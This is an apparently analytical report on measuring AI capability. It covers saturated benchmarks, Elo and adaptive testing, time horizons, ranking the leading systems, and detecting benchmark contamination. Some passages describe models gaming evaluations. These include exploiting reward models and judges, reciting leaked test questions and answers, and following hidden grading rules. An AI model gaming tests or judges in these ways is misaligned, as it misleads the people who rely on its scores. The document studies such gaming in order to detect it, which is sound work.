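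An agent passes only if it meets the threshold for every measure in every case. In one video-generation task, the agent's code must run in at most 96 percent of the original's time while keeping almost the same image quality, so an agent that reproduced the original code from memory would fail.

The best of twelve agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58 percent of the 48 tasks, and all twelve failed the same 16. Mang and colleagues put agents and tasks on a common scale adapted from the Epoch index, where the median task's difficulty roughly matched the strongest agent's ability. The test therefore has plenty of headroom, but its precision is limited because, with one attempt at each task, the pass rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

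The pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and the finer scores are capped too. In a task about compressing a language model's working memory, an agent that answers every test question correctly gets 87.5 points at the speed of the original code, 88.8 at twice that speed, and the full 100 only at a thousand times that speed. Each doubling of speed adds little more than a point. A designer who wants a scale with no upper limit could report the speed ratio itself, or its logarithm.

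A margin also reflects only what the designer chose to measure. In a task about private database lookups, the model Muse Wonder 1.0 shrank each lookup far more than any other passing agent, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller reduction. In a circuit design task, one of the largest circuits scored highest because the score rewarded speed and ignored size. Developers who optimise for such a score will tend to sacrifice qualities it doesn't measure.

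### Head-to-head play and adaptive tests

In head-to-head play, the opponent takes the place of the task. The Elo system, which chess players use, predicts system A's average result against system B as

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as before, and a 400-point rating lead means that A should score about 91 percent of the available points. Opponents get stronger as AI improves, so nobody has to write harder tasks. But if one system wins every game, the results only set a lower limit on its rating. Some games also have a ceiling, such as noughts and crosses, where all competent players draw.

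Ratings also describe success against a particular group of opponents. A developer can train a system to exploit the current leaders' weaknesses, but this may not help it against other opponents. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that ratings based on people's votes on answers, rather than on games, may reward long or assertive answers over accurate ones. Head-to-head results are therefore more useful as one component of a machine intelligence quotient than as its whole basis.

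An adaptive test chooses each task according to how the system has done so far. In item response theory, the information a task provides about ability is

a² × P × (1 − P)

which is greatest when the system has an even chance of solving it. With equal slopes, 100 tasks at a 50 percent chance provide as much information as about 530 tasks at 95 percent. The examiner can therefore use a shorter test and expose fewer tasks to developers.

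Adaptive selection does not create harder tasks. It needs a large collection of tasks whose difficulty the examiner has estimated from systems that have already taken them. It can also make the best tasks less informative, because developers of similar systems will keep receiving the same ones. The examiner can avoid this by choosing at random among, say, the twenty most suitable tasks.

### Comparing solutions to tasks that everyone solves

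When all the leading systems solve a task, they may still solve it in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study published in October by researchers at LASR Labs and other institutes, tested whether these differences reveal ability. The researchers recreated saturation from past results, which allowed them to check their estimates:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next.
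2. They called a task saturated if the three best models of the earlier group had all solved it.
3. They collected transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools, but kept only those of correct solutions to saturated tasks.
4. They estimated each new model's ability from its transcripts, and compared the estimate with its measured ability on the harder tasks.

The most accurate method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which came from the more capable model. Its mean squared error on 16 new models was 0.26, or a typical error of about half a unit of ability. Giving every new model the average ability of the previous group produced a mean squared error of 1.37.

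That baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones. A fairer baseline would have added the normal half-yearly improvement. The judge beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin on programming and cybersecurity tasks, but not on science and mathematics tasks.

The method failed when models changed in kind. In early 2025 the judge underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. An examiner most needs a warning when progress suddenly speeds up, and here the method would not have given one. The judge's error also roughly tripled or quadrupled in three of the four areas when it could not see the models' reasoning, which commercial developers often keep private. It still beat the baseline for all six commercial models tested this way on programming.

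The study does not test what happens when developers optimise for the judge. Simple features such as transcript length predicted ability poorly, so padding alone would probably not help. But a developer could train a model to produce transcripts that the judge rates highly, as models learned to exploit reward models in experiments by Gao and colleagues. An examiner can use the judge's estimates to decide which systems to test further, but should keep the judge private and leave its estimates out of the published score.

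### When to retire a component

The examiner needs to replace a component before it saturates, so that the old and new tests overlap. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, scores between 10 and 90 percent cover about 21 points on the Epoch scale. If the replacement has the same slope and is more than 21 points harder, no system will score between 10 and 90 percent on both tests, and the link between them will be poor.

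El Filali and Bedar advise that leading models should score between 0.1 and 10 percent on a new test, which leaves the most room for progress. That is too hard for linking the new test to an old one. If the leading system scores 70 percent on the old test and 10 percent on the new one, and both have slopes of 0.21, only that system is in the useful range on both. If it scores 25 percent on the new test instead, systems up to 5 scale points behind it can also serve as links.

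The following rule takes this into account:

1. **At 70 percent, start the replacement.** When the best system reaches 70 percent on a component, the examiner introduces a new one on which that system scores about 25 percent. The new component does not count towards the index yet.
2. **Run both for at least two quarters.** At 14 points a year, the best system takes between five and six months to get from 70 to 90 percent on a component with a slope of 0.21. At least ten systems from several developers should take both tests under the same conditions and score between 10 and 90 percent on each. If a single system places the new test with an error of 4 points, ten unrelated ones reduce the error to 1.3.
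3. **Check the link.** The examiner recalculates it without each developer's systems in turn, and without any component that may have leaked. If the new test moves by more than 2 points, the overlap continues for another quarter.
4. **Retire the old component.** This happens when the best system passes 90 percent, or when the gap between the first and fifth systems stays below 3.9 standard errors of a single score for two quarters. Five equally good systems would exceed that gap only about one time in twenty. For 1,000 items and scores around 90 percent, the limit is 3.6 points, so the benchmark with scores from 92 to 89 percent would have to go.
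5. **Keep the old results.** New systems no longer take the retired test, but its scores stay in the data so that older systems keep their place on the scale.

Before retiring a component, the examiner should check it for faulty tasks, since these can hold scores down, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. If the leading scores are close together but low, repairing the component or waiting for better systems may be enough.

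The examiner also has to decide whether new data may change old results. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as scores come in, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Zhu instead estimates the difficulties of the linking benchmarks first and then holds them fixed. This stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but it also preserves any error in those estimates. For a score that affects contracts or investment, the examiner can keep each published value under a version number and release corrections once a year, with the old and new values side by side.

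Openly released models can make the links more trustworthy. If the examiner downloads ten of them before anyone writes the new tasks, their developers cannot train those copies on the tasks. The examiner can run the same copies every quarter, and any change in their average score must come from the tasks or the test conditions. These models will eventually score near zero on the hardest tasks, so the examiner has to add newer models before the oldest stop being useful.

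## Measuring the strongest system

A test measures the strongest system least precisely, because most of the tasks are too easy for that system. This is also the measurement people care about most. Customers and investors want to know which system leads, and regulators worry most about a system more capable than any before it.

### Why precision falls at the top

A task's information about ability, a² × P × (1 − P), is small when the system is almost certain to solve it. The standard error of the estimated ability is

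SE = 1 / √(total information from all tasks)

If 100 tasks have a slope of 1 and a difficulty equal to the system's ability, each provides 0.25 units of information. The total is 25, so the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2. The table shows how the standard error changes when the tasks are too easy.

| Ability minus task difficulty | Expected score | Standard error with 100 tasks | Tasks needed for an error of 0.2 |
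|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 553 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 1,415 |

Each answer also changes the estimated ability far more when the score is near the maximum. Going from 50 to 51 correct answers raises the estimate by 0.04 units, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.7. If the answer key is wrong for two of the 100 tasks, a system that solves all of them scores 98, and the examiner estimates its ability at only 3.9 units above the tasks' difficulty.

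A perfect score puts a lower limit on a system's ability but no upper limit, because a higher ability always fits the score better. A system whose ability is less than 3.5 units above the tasks' difficulty would solve all 100 tasks less than 5 percent of the time. Bayesian methods still give a finite estimate because they start from an assumption about how abilities are distributed, but that assumption largely determines how far the estimate lies above the lower limit.

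Real estimates are lopsided in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90 percent interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends 4.4 points above the estimate and only 2.5 below it, so the data set a tighter limit on how weak the model could be than on how strong it could be.

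A cap on the score, like easy tasks, hides differences between the strongest systems. In ARC-AGI-3, a system that uses 87 percent as many actions as the human baseline earns the maximum score for a level, and one that uses 20 percent earns no more. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as the baseline, well below the number needed for the maximum. Once the leading systems all reach the cap on most levels, their ranking depends on the few levels where they fail or use too many actions, and even a large advantage on the other levels doesn't affect it.

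The cap prevents a very efficient result on one level from dominating the total score. Without it, a system that needed a tenth of the baseline's actions on one level would score 10² = 100 there, as much as it would earn by matching the baseline on a hundred levels of equal weight. A designer can keep the cap in the main score and publish the uncapped ratios beside it, for example as a median.

### Rare scores and older test takers

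Publishers of human IQ tests have the same difficulty with very high scores. About one person in 31,600 has an IQ of 160 or higher, which is four standard deviations above the mean. A norm sample of 2,200 people has only a 7 percent chance of including anyone at that level. Within a single age group of 200, four or five people will typically score above 130, and usually nobody will score above 145. A reported IQ of 160 is therefore an extrapolation that assumes the bell curve continues beyond the people the publisher tested.

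When tests for their age are too easy to distinguish between gifted children, psychologists can give them tests written for older people, a method called above-level testing. In the early 1970s, Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University began giving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, to twelve- and thirteen-year-olds. Children who had all scored near the ceiling of tests for their own age got widely different scores on the SAT.

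Stanley needed harder questions whose difficulty was known. The SAT's publisher knew how hard each question was because many thousands of older students had already taken the test. If Stanley had written equally hard questions and given them only to twelve-year-olds, too few children could have solved them to establish their difficulty.

The strongest AI system has no older test takers, but one partial substitute is the next generation of systems. If the examiner keeps every answer, they can use next year's models to learn how hard this year's unsolved tasks were and correct the old estimates. The corrections come too late to help decide whether to release the system, and different tasks may be hard for later models.

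Weaker systems with extra help could fill the gap sooner. An examiner could give a well-studied model ten times its usual reasoning budget, or a series of hints, and record which hard tasks it begins to solve. But the help may make one hard task trivial and leave another as hard as before.

The third substitute is people with more time. A programmer who cannot finish a task in an hour may finish it in a week, so test designers can rank tasks by human working time, even tasks well beyond what current systems can do.

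### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of a task by how long a professional software engineer needs to complete it. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. METR has 228 software tasks in 79 families of related tasks. Engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate.

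METR then fits a curve. In the version with one slope for all systems, the probability P of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂ t

α is the system's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes, where the right-hand side is zero. With α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the system's chance on a task of 128 minutes is 27 percent.

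Tasks can always take longer, so the scale has no fixed top, and a horizon of four hours is easier to understand than an index value of 150. But the scale assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October on METR's public results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line implied by this assumption with a flexible curve, and in a second version they also estimated each task's difficulty separately.

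They found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check the new curves, they repeatedly fitted them to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both versions of the curve predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be statistically clear.

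The correction matters most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. They also estimated the systems' ability and noticed that METR's published horizons follow those estimates, once rescaled, more closely than they follow the corrected horizons. METR's numbers may therefore be better as a general measure of software ability than as literal working times.

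In their data, 83 percent of the sets of runs by one system on one task were all successes or all failures. If repeated runs were independent, the figure should have been about 60 percent. A tenth run on the same task therefore adds much less information, and so less precision, than a run on a new one.

The tasks end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian think longer ones will be difficult to add. Anything beyond that is an extrapolation, as with an IQ of 160. For example, the straight line might give a system a horizon of 120 hours, two doublings past the longest task. If difficulty rises half as fast beyond 30 hours, the same ability corresponds to four doublings, or 480 hours. If it rises twice as fast, the horizon is 60 hours. The existing tasks can't distinguish between these cases.

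In some fields, how long a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found a low correlation between the two for tasks that involve understanding videos, and a later study by other researchers found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

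### Ranking the leaders

When the top scores are imprecise, the order of the leading systems is uncertain. Suppose one system is truly 3 points better than another, and each score has a standard error of 4. The difference between the scores then has a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points, so the better system scores higher only about 70 percent of the time. If it is truly 3 points better than each of four equally good rivals, it ranks first about 41 percent of the time.

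Matching the difficulty of tasks to the systems' ability would greatly reduce measurement error. If the errors of 4 points came from tasks four units too easy, the same number of matched tasks would reduce them to about 1.1 points and raise the chance of ranking two systems correctly from 70 to 98 percent. Giving both systems the same tasks also helps, because some of the luck in choosing tasks then affects both equally. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, this alone would raise the chance from 70 to 77 percent.

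Readers can also underestimate how much a comparison shows, because they often take overlapping intervals to mean a tie. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 an index value of 147.1 and Google's slightly older Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6, with overlapping 90 percent intervals. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, there is still about a 92 percent chance that o3 is really ahead. A designer should therefore publish the probability that each system is better than the one ranked just below it.

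Adding tasks removes chance errors, but not the effect of other qualities that raise the score. In *Why the tails come apart*, Gregory Lewis (2015) explains why such qualities matter most among the top scorers. In the essay's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, they will probably be unremarkable in conscientiousness, and none is likely to be two standard deviations above average in it because the group is so small. About 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and around eleven of them will also be at least two above average in conscientiousness. Those eleven are richer than a typical member of the more intelligent group.

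With these numbers, the richest person comes from the larger, less intelligent group about 77 percent of the time. The correlation between intelligence and wealth in this model is 0.71. If conscientiousness counts half as much, the correlation rises to 0.89, and the richest person still comes from the larger group almost one time in four.

For an AI test, capability corresponds to intelligence and the score corresponds to wealth. The second factor is whatever else raises the score, such as familiarity with the format. Lewis's argument depends on there being many systems just behind the best. It probably applies to most rankings because, although only a few companies compete for first place, each may train dozens of variants, and a public leaderboard can list hundreds of models.

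Lewis concludes that the top scorer is still the best single guess, because nobody knows which of the others is better. For a buyer who can try more than one system, Lewis recommends comparing the leading group on the buyer's own work. That group might include every system within 9 points of the top when the standard errors are 4.

### A score far above the trend

When a new system scores far above the trend, the examiner has to decide whether to believe the score. The first step is to calculate how unusual it is. Suppose the previous leader scored 150 six months ago and the best scores have risen by 14 points a year. The trend then predicts 157, but the new system scores 165. If the score has a standard error of 3 points and leading systems typically scatter by 2 points around the trend, the combined error is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points. The excess of 8 points is 2.2 times the combined error,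 and an excess at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 75 systems. But if the examiner tests twenty such systems a year, chance will produce at least one such excess in 23 percent of years.

The remaining explanations need further tests.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck among many entrants | Run the same version again, on the old tasks and on new ones | The excess shrinks on both |
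| Changed harness | Run the new system in the old harness, and an older system in the new one | The new system loses its lead, or the older one gains as much |
| Contamination | Compare the old tasks with equally hard ones written after the system's training | The excess remains on the old tasks and vanishes on the new ones |
| Fault in the scale | Leave out each component in turn, and use a scale built from other tasks | The excess depends on one or two components |
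| Real advance | Try unfamiliar kinds of task and ordinary work | The excess survives the other checks and also appears here |

A system can look contaminated when the test happens to include tasks that suit it, because its high score persists when it repeats those tasks and disappears on new ones. Luck rarely raises a score by more than two or three standard errors, so a larger gain suggests contamination. A leak also usually raises the score on tasks from one source, including some that the system should have found very hard.

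Several explanations can each account for part of the excess. If using the old harness reduces the 8-point excess by 3 points and using new tasks reduces it by another 1, the remaining 4 points are barely larger than the combined error. The examiner can then say that the system is strong, but has no good evidence that it broke the trend.

A second scale is useful only if it does not share the first one's faults. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and considered this consistent with a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects that both accelerations could reflect a common measurement artefact, because people build benchmarks in response to existing models. If benchmark designers choose tasks that current models can almost do, both indices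 may speed up even if capabilities are improving no faster than before.

A bend in the trend may also come from uneven spacing in the scale. The components that link old and new tests are the first place to look. In Zhu's data, developers supplied 40 percent of the scores on the linking benchmarks and 19 percent on the others, so any exaggeration by developers would distort the scale most through the linking benchmarks.

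### The case of Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026 Google DeepMind had to explain why its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the steady upward trend in its internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as its first finding on this subject.

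An outside test supports the view that Argon is a real advance. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 on a separate index, 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside the smaller Flash class. Luck is unlikely to explain gaps that large. But Argon only tied with GPT-6 Astra and scored one point more than GPT-6.1 Sol, so Google had caught up with its competitors rather than passed them.

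Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months. If the internal trend includes the Flash models released in between, a larger model would probably score above that trend even if nothing about Google's research had changed. The examiner should also compare Argon with a trend through the larger models alone.

Contamination probably explains little of the outside result. Artificial Analysis attributes the gains to fewer hallucinations and stronger agentic abilities, and memorising answers would not make a model guess less often on questions it can't answer. Training aimed at this kind of test could still have helped, so testing the model on new tasks would be worthwhile.

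The harness is a more plausible cause. On ARC-AGI-3, Argon gained almost 48 points from its developer's memory features, more than either of its main rivals did. If Google added such features to its internal tests when it introduced Argon, they could explain much of the excess. Argon also wrote an average of 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per task on the outside index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so some of its score may come from longer reasoning. An examiner could check this by giving Argon and its predecessors the same token limit.

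All of this makes a real advance the most likely explanation, but its cause is less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, but both could be true if AI assistance contributes a lot and only offsets the growing difficulty of further progress, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

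Later models can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a one-time increase in computing power lifts Google's scores by 5 points and the pace of improvement stays at 14 points a year. If AI assistance had instead raised the pace to 20 points a year, a model released ten months later would also be 5 points above the old trend. After two years, scores would still be 5 points above that trend in the first case, but 12 points above it in the second. The comparison fails if Google keeps increasing its investment faster than before, so the examiner also needs to know how much computing power went into each model.

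The usual statistical search for such a change also has a limitation. Ho and colleagues looked for a single date on which progress sped up, but they acknowledge that real accelerations may be more gradual. A gradual acceleration would produce a series of scores above the trend, each by a margin small enough to dismiss as chance. An examiner should therefore combine the deviations of successive leaders. If four independent scores each exceed the trend by 3 points with an error of 3.6, any one of them could easily be chance, but their average excess has an error of only 1.8 and is less likely to be due to chance.

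## Checking the score and deciding what may depend on it

A score that lies on the trend can still mislead, because developers' tuning may have produced part of the trend. The examiner therefore has to check expected rises as well as surprising ones.

### Writing the test a second time

A model that has learned to solve a kind of problem should do about equally well on new problems of that kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers had people write a parallel test of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. The researchers then discarded some problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

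The comparison works only if both tests are equally hard. People shown four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, and guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both, but models this weak solve few problems of either kind.

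The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models scored lower, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of this pattern. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, hardly dropped. With about 1,200 problems in each test and scores near 80 percent, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of 1.6 points. A 2-point drop in one model therefore means little, but a similar drop across a whole family is hard to attribute to chance.

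Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap between its scores on the two tests. The company probably didn't clean the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones. A parallel test can therefore miss contamination, though in that case the contamination has barely distorted the score. The test also misses practice on similar problems, because that raises both scores.

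Newer studies have found gaps on some benchmarks but not on others. *VeRA* (2026) gave 16 models fresh variants of problems from existing benchmarks. Scores fell noticeably only on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose problems have circulated widely. On a benchmark of similar difficulty that few people use, the average fell by 1.04 points. This comparison makes the result convincing, because variants that were simply harder should have lowered both scores noticeably.

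A new edition of an exam can also serve as a rough parallel test. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) used the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges and compared the 2025 questions with those from 2019 to 2024. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the new questions, o3 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3, while openly released models scored slightly higher. But with only 190 new questions, each new score has a standard error of about 3 points, so none of the drops is clear evidence of leaked questions by itself. The leading models were 28 to 37 points ahead of the open ones on the new exam, so leaked questions can't explain their lead.

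The drops are larger in programming. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated a study by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 percent on the original tasks to 62.5 percent on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0. These drops are hard to interpret without a control like the one in *VeRA*, because the changes may have made the tasks harder for everyone, including models that had never seen the originals. The examiner could check this by giving both versions to human programmers, or to a model trained before the originals appeared.

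### Changing the wording

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Each model answered every question in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a form that referred to its topic indirectly. A model that relies on remembered wording should do worse on the altered forms. But each subject had only about 17 questions, so one answer moves a subject's score by about 6 points.

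A model may also score lower on reworded questions for reasons unrelated to memory. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested models in English and Spanish and scored each answer option using the paraphrase to which the model gave the highest probability. This narrowed the score gap between the languages, even for models with 120 billion parameters, so part of the original gap came from phrasing rather than knowledge.

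Several rewordings of the test questions are better than one. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on the original wording. If it scores between 71 and 74 percent on five rewordings, the gap suggests that it has memorised the original. If the rewordings give 74, 77, 79, 82 and 83 percent, the model is just sensitive to phrasing. Changing only the numbers in a problem is a weaker check, because a model that has learned the routine for that problem will still pass.

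### Looking for the test in the training data

A developer can search its training data for test questions, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. This method misses paraphrases, and outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models. They can search the web instead, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* points out that a question's presence online doesn't prove that a model memorised it.

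Outsiders can also look for signs of leaked questions in a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between their scores on the old and new tests, but this probability explained only about a third of the variation in those gaps. Another method hides one of a question's answer options and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three leading models did this correctly less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. The researchers suspect that patterns in some of the new questions helped the models guess, so a correct guess alone doesn't prove a leak. New questions can show how often a model guesses correctly without a leak.

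*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports much stronger evidence. The researchers tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions of the test in order, with their solutions. In one case it reproduced a typo, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. They then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

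| Benchmark | Leaked questions | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Success on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86–87% |

This correction lowered ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 percent and moved the model from first to last of the four. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but the corrected score is a penalty rather than an estimate of ability. ERNIE solved all six HumanEval problems that it had not recited, but it may have trained on those too, so measuring its ability requires new problems.

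Even when a model recites a test question exactly, it may not have seen that question in training. On WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, all four models appeared to have seen 13 to 14 percent of the questions. But WinoGrande's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce the second sentence of a pair from the first.

Most leading companies don't release their base models, so examiners have to look for other signs in finished agents. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appear only in the hidden grading tests. Its predecessor did so on one. In another probe, on a task to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the grader checks. A trained musician might guess similar ranges, so this example is suggestive at best. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported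 the pattern, found better evidence when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old rule.

### Successes that skill cannot explain

Solving tasks that should be nearly impossible can also be a sign of contamination. It was one of the signs that led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the two reasons for the decision.

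The faults made the contamination easier to see. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks and found such overly strict tests in 35.5 percent of them, and tests for features that the description left out in another 18.8 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them shows that it remembered the required parameter from a later version of the software.

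OpenAI's figures also imply a ceiling on the score a system can reach through skill alone. The audit found 82 faulty tasks among the benchmark's 500, so a system that fails all of these and solves everything else scores 83.6 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which left less than 3 points to gain through skill. A score of 90 percent would have been a warning sign that the system was passing faulty tasks by some other means.

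To see how far the contamination had spread, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced details of some of the original fixes. GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given them away, so a second model checked the conversations for leaks. The results show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

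A designer can set such traps deliberately. Suppose a multiple-choice test includes 20 questions with wrong answers in the answer key. A strong system that has never seen the key will give very few of those wrong answers, while a system that trained on a leaked key may give most of them. The examiner leaves these questions out of the score. The trap detects training on leaked answers, but not practice on similar questions.

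### Tasks the developer did not target

Even if a system passes all these checks, its new ability may be useful only on tasks like those in the test, so the examiner also needs to try it on tasks from elsewhere. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to large software projects, written by working engineers, and kept 76 of the tasks private. The grading fails work that a project's maintainers would reject. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent, GPT-6 Astra 63.7 and Claude Fable 5.1 46.5, though the difference between the first two could be due to chance. Pigott chose the final tasks because current models did poorly on them, which partly explains the low scores.

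Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had beaten it by 17 points in Pigott's test. The models ran in different harnesses in the two tests, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks. If repeated runs on a task usually give the same result, a score near 39 percent on ten tasks has a standard error of up to 15 points. An outside test this small can reveal a total failure to transfer, but it can't rank the leading models.

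Outside tasks can differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for six systems on two versions of the company's programming benchmark. On version 1.1, the systems scored between 47.0 and 54.6 percent. On version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, while SWE-2 lost 26 and fell from third place to last. SWE-2 may have depended more on familiarity with the old version. But the reference solutions for the new tasks change 89 percent more lines of code, so SWE-2 may instead be worse at large changes.

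All three tests are closer to real work than school mathematics is, but none of them measures what an employer gains from a better model. An employer could measure this by giving the old model to some randomly chosen teams and the new one to others, then comparing their finished work after a few months. Developers release models so quickly that both might be out of date by the time the result arrived. The result would still show how much a 10-point rise in the score had been worth, which would help in judging the next rise.

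### A development test and an audit test

These checks are too slow to run on every version of a model. A team that tries fifty training mixtures a month needs a quick test to choose between them, and using it this way will gradually make it less accurate. The answer is to keep two tests, one for development and one for audits. The team can run the development test every day and optimise for it as much as it likes. A separate group holds the audit test and runs it rarely, perhaps once a quarter, and nobody may use its results to choose between training runs.

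This last rule matters even if the audit tasks stay secret, because a team that keeps the version with the best audit score is selecting partly for luck, and repeated scores reveal information about the tasks. After a bad audit, the developer can delay the release, look for the cause and replace the development test. But if it keeps retraining until the model passes, the audit becomes a second development test.

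The audit also has to be large enough to distinguish overfitting from chance. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on 400 public puzzles and 100 semi-private ones, using the semi-private set to look for overfitting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 82.8 percent on the public puzzles and 75.7 percent on the semi-private ones at the lower of two computing budgets. The gap of 7.1 points has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 semi-private puzzles, the standard error would have been 2.3 points.

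Suppose a new version of a model raises the development score from 60 to 72 percent and the audit score from 55 to 60 percent. Each test has 1,000 tasks, and the old and new versions get different results on roughly 200 tasks in each test, so each rise has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The audit shows a real improvement of somewhere between 2 and 8 points. The development score rose 7 points more than the audit score, and the standard error of that difference is 2 points, so chance errors in the tests are unlikely to explain it.

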